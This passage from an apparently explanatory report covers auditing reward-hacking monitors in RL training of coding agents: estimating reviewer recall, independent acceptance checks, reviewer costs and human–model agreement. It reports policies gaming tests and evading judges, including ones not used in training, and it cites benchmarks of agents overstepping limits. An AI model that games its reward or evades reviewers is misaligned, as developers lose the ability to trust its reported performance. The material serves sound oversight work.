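A smaller audit would be less precise and could overstate recall. If people had checked only 50 unflagged attempts, they would have had a 36% chance of finding no hacks and estimating recall at 100%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied the same calculation for searches of large document collections, such as those in lawsuits. In one example, the true recall was 25%, but samples of 100 documents from each group gave an average estimate of 31%. He also notes that people who evaluate their own work have a perverse incentive to use small samples, which are less likely to turn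 up something they missed.

When a random sample contains no hacks, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate, which is 3 divided by the number of checks. For 300 clean checks, that limit is 1%. The exact limit, found by solving (1 − x)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, is 0.99%. But 1% of 9,800 attempts is 98 missed hacks, so if the reviewer caught 120, its recall could still be as low as 55%.

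Shen and colleagues repeated 20 reviews to see how often the verdict changed. No verdict changed, but the 95% interval for the rate of change extended to 16%.

A developer can estimate the number of missed hacks more precisely with the same number of checks by sampling some groups more heavily. Suppose 800 of the unflagged attempts had suspicion scores just below the threshold and 20% of them were hacks, compared with 0.4% of the other 9,000. Checking 200 from each group and scaling each result up to the size of its group would reduce the standard error of the estimate from about 69 to 46.

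Checking only flagged attempts does not measure recall. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that a manual inspection of 400 submissions its criterion had labelled as hacks confirmed all 400. This is strong evidence that the criterion's positive labels are right, but it does not show how many hacks the criterion missed.

### Checks for accepting the trained model

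The final checks should use nothing that influenced the run. This excludes the training reviewer and the scoring tests, as well as the reserved tests if the developer used them to choose a checkpoint. The developer can still use a reviewer withheld from training, new hidden tests and human review. Each check should cover both the starting policy and the trained one, preferably on new tasks.

*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) used a weaker check, tracking the policy's reward on held-out examples but scoring them with the training judge. This can show that the gains extend beyond the training prompts, but a policy that had learned to fool the judge would score well on both the training and held-out examples. The paper acknowledges that it did not measure the judge's agreement with people or other judges.

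*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) comes closer with policies for medical and scientific questions. It used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B as the training judge and kept a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, for evaluation only. The check is more independent for the policies trained against the Qwen judge, because GPT-OSS-20B is from the same family as the evaluator and may share its weaknesses. Using a judge from a different family still offers limited protection, since the policies in Wong and colleagues' runs also evaded judges they hadn't been trained against. Bad results from a withheld reviewer are therefore a reason to reject the model, but accepting it takes more evidence than good results from that reviewer.

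Shen and colleagues' reviews support the same caution. Of the 90 changes, 55 passed the ordinary tests but were wrong according to stronger tests and a later check of the labels. The reviewers could read the repository and run their own tests, yet every combination of model and effort accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes. The errors in these changes were mostly unintended bugs, so the figure doesn't estimate how often reviewers catch hacks. It may also overstate the reviewers' mistakes, because a model that examined the labels judged that in 32 of the 55 cases the issue might not require the tested behaviour.

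The choice of tasks affects this check too. Given only the issue text, Opus 5.5 reproduced 67% of the changed lines in the official fixes, not counting lines already in the issue. When the fix appeared to influence a review, Opus accepted 71% of the wrong changes, compared with 46% in other reviews. Harder changes might explain the difference, but tasks newer than the reviewer's training data are still safer.

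New hidden tests help measure how much of the improvement is real. Suppose training raises the pass rate on the ordinary tests from 30% to 55%, while the share of attempts that also pass the new tests rises from 27% to 40%. The gain is then 13 percentage points when the new tests are included, instead of 25. The new tests can also reject correct changes, so it helps to read a sample of the additional failures before attributing them to the policy. When Shen and colleagues rechecked 60 changes that stronger tests had rejected, they judged eight to be correct. Seven had failed over a detail that the issue didn't specify, and the eighth had failed a broken test.

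Human review is the only one of the three checks that can cover off-task changes without relying on another model's judgement. Reviewers shouldn't know which policy wrote a change, and the changes they review should include some of known quality. METR (2026), for example, included 47 human fixes that had already been merged. Maintainers accepted 68% of them, and METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by that figure, so an agent with 34% of its work accepted would score 50%.

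The developer should write down the acceptance criteria before seeing the results. Shen and colleagues, for example, registered a prediction that with Opus, medium effort would cost at least 30% less than high effort. The saving was 20%, and they reported that the prediction had failed. Without a threshold on record, they could easily have presented 20% as a success.

### What a review costs

In Shen and colleagues' data, the cost of a review depends more on the model than on the effort setting. At the same effort, Opus cost at least 15 times as much as Haiku, while moving from low to high effort multiplied a model's cost by 2 to 3.4. The last column of the table multiplies the average cost of a review in their data by 25,000, roughly the number of attempts in one training step for MiMo-V2.6.

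| Reviewer and effort | Cost per review | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected | Cost of 25,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, low | $0.002 | 78% | 6% | $58 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | $0.008 | 51% | 11% | $195 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | $0.047 | 49% | 9% | $1,175 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | $0.095 | 47% | 6% | $2,365 |
| Opus 5.5, high | $0.120 | 45% | 6% | $3,005 |

Over 100 steps, Opus at high effort would cost about $300,000 and Haiku at high effort about $20,000. The sample is too small to show whether Haiku at high effort is less accurate than Opus at medium effort. A developer could reasonably use a cheap reviewer for every attempt and an expensive one for the audits, and can save more by reviewing only the attempts that pass.

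Using an older model to read whole trajectories costs about as much as using the larger reviewers in the table. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026) estimates a cost of about $2,750 for GPT-4o to judge 38,382 trajectories of about 28,000 input tokens each, or about 7 cents per trajectory.

Judging an agent's work can cost more than running the agent. *UserSWE* (2026) tests agents in long conversations with simulated users. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the judge cost a median of 72.3 yuan per task, while the agent cost an average of 4.3 yuan. For Claude Fable 5.1, the corresponding figures were 46.4 and 710.5 yuan. A developer training a cheap model may therefore spend most of the budget on the reviewer.

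People review more slowly. If we assume ten minutes per attempt, the 600 checks in the audit example would take 100 hours, and a second opinion on each would double that.

### How often people agree

Raw agreement is a poor measure when hacks are rare, because two people who label everything honest will agree almost all the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

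Pₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each person uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

If two people each flag 10 of 1,000 attempts but never the same one, they agree on 98% of attempts. Chance agreement is 0.99² + 0.01² = 98.02%, so kappa is about −0.01. If five of the attempts they flag are the same, raw agreement rises only to 99%, but kappa rises to 0.49.

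Reviewers can agree closely when definitions are clear. The three engineers who checked the TRACE trajectories for Deshpande and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.82, although they rejected more examples in subjective categories such as padding code to make it look complex. The METR maintainers' 68% acceptance rate for human-written changes shows more disagreement about whether a change is good enough to merge. But on average they judged these changes to be 90% of the way to mergeable, so much of the disagreement was about final details.

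Agreement between people and models also depends on the type of fault. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of agents overstepping their limits, Gemini 3 Flash's agreement with human labels had a kappa of 0.85 for file-reading violations and 0.37 for instruction-following violations. Kappa was −0.01 for unauthorised changes to the system environment, which the paper attributes largely to how rare those violations were. *AgentLens* (2026) reports only an impression, from informal experiments, that a model agreed with annotators at least as well as they agreed with one another.

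Two models that agree can still both be wrong. The two judges in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, agreed on 93.6% of runs. A person also labelled 23 of the runs where the judges agreed, and the person's label matched theirs on only 18. The researchers chose mostly difficult cases for human labelling, so the judges' overall accuracy was probably higher.

Small labelling errors can distort an audit of rare hacks. If the people checking the 400 unflagged attempts wrongly labelled 1% of the honest ones as hacks, about four of the eight hacks they found would actually be honest attempts. Correcting those labels would lower the estimated number of missed hacks from 196 to 98 and raise the reviewer's estimated recall from 38% to 55%. A second person should check every hack found among the unflagged attempts. They should also check some of the attempts labelled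 honest, because a hack missed there would make the reviewer's recall look higher than it is.
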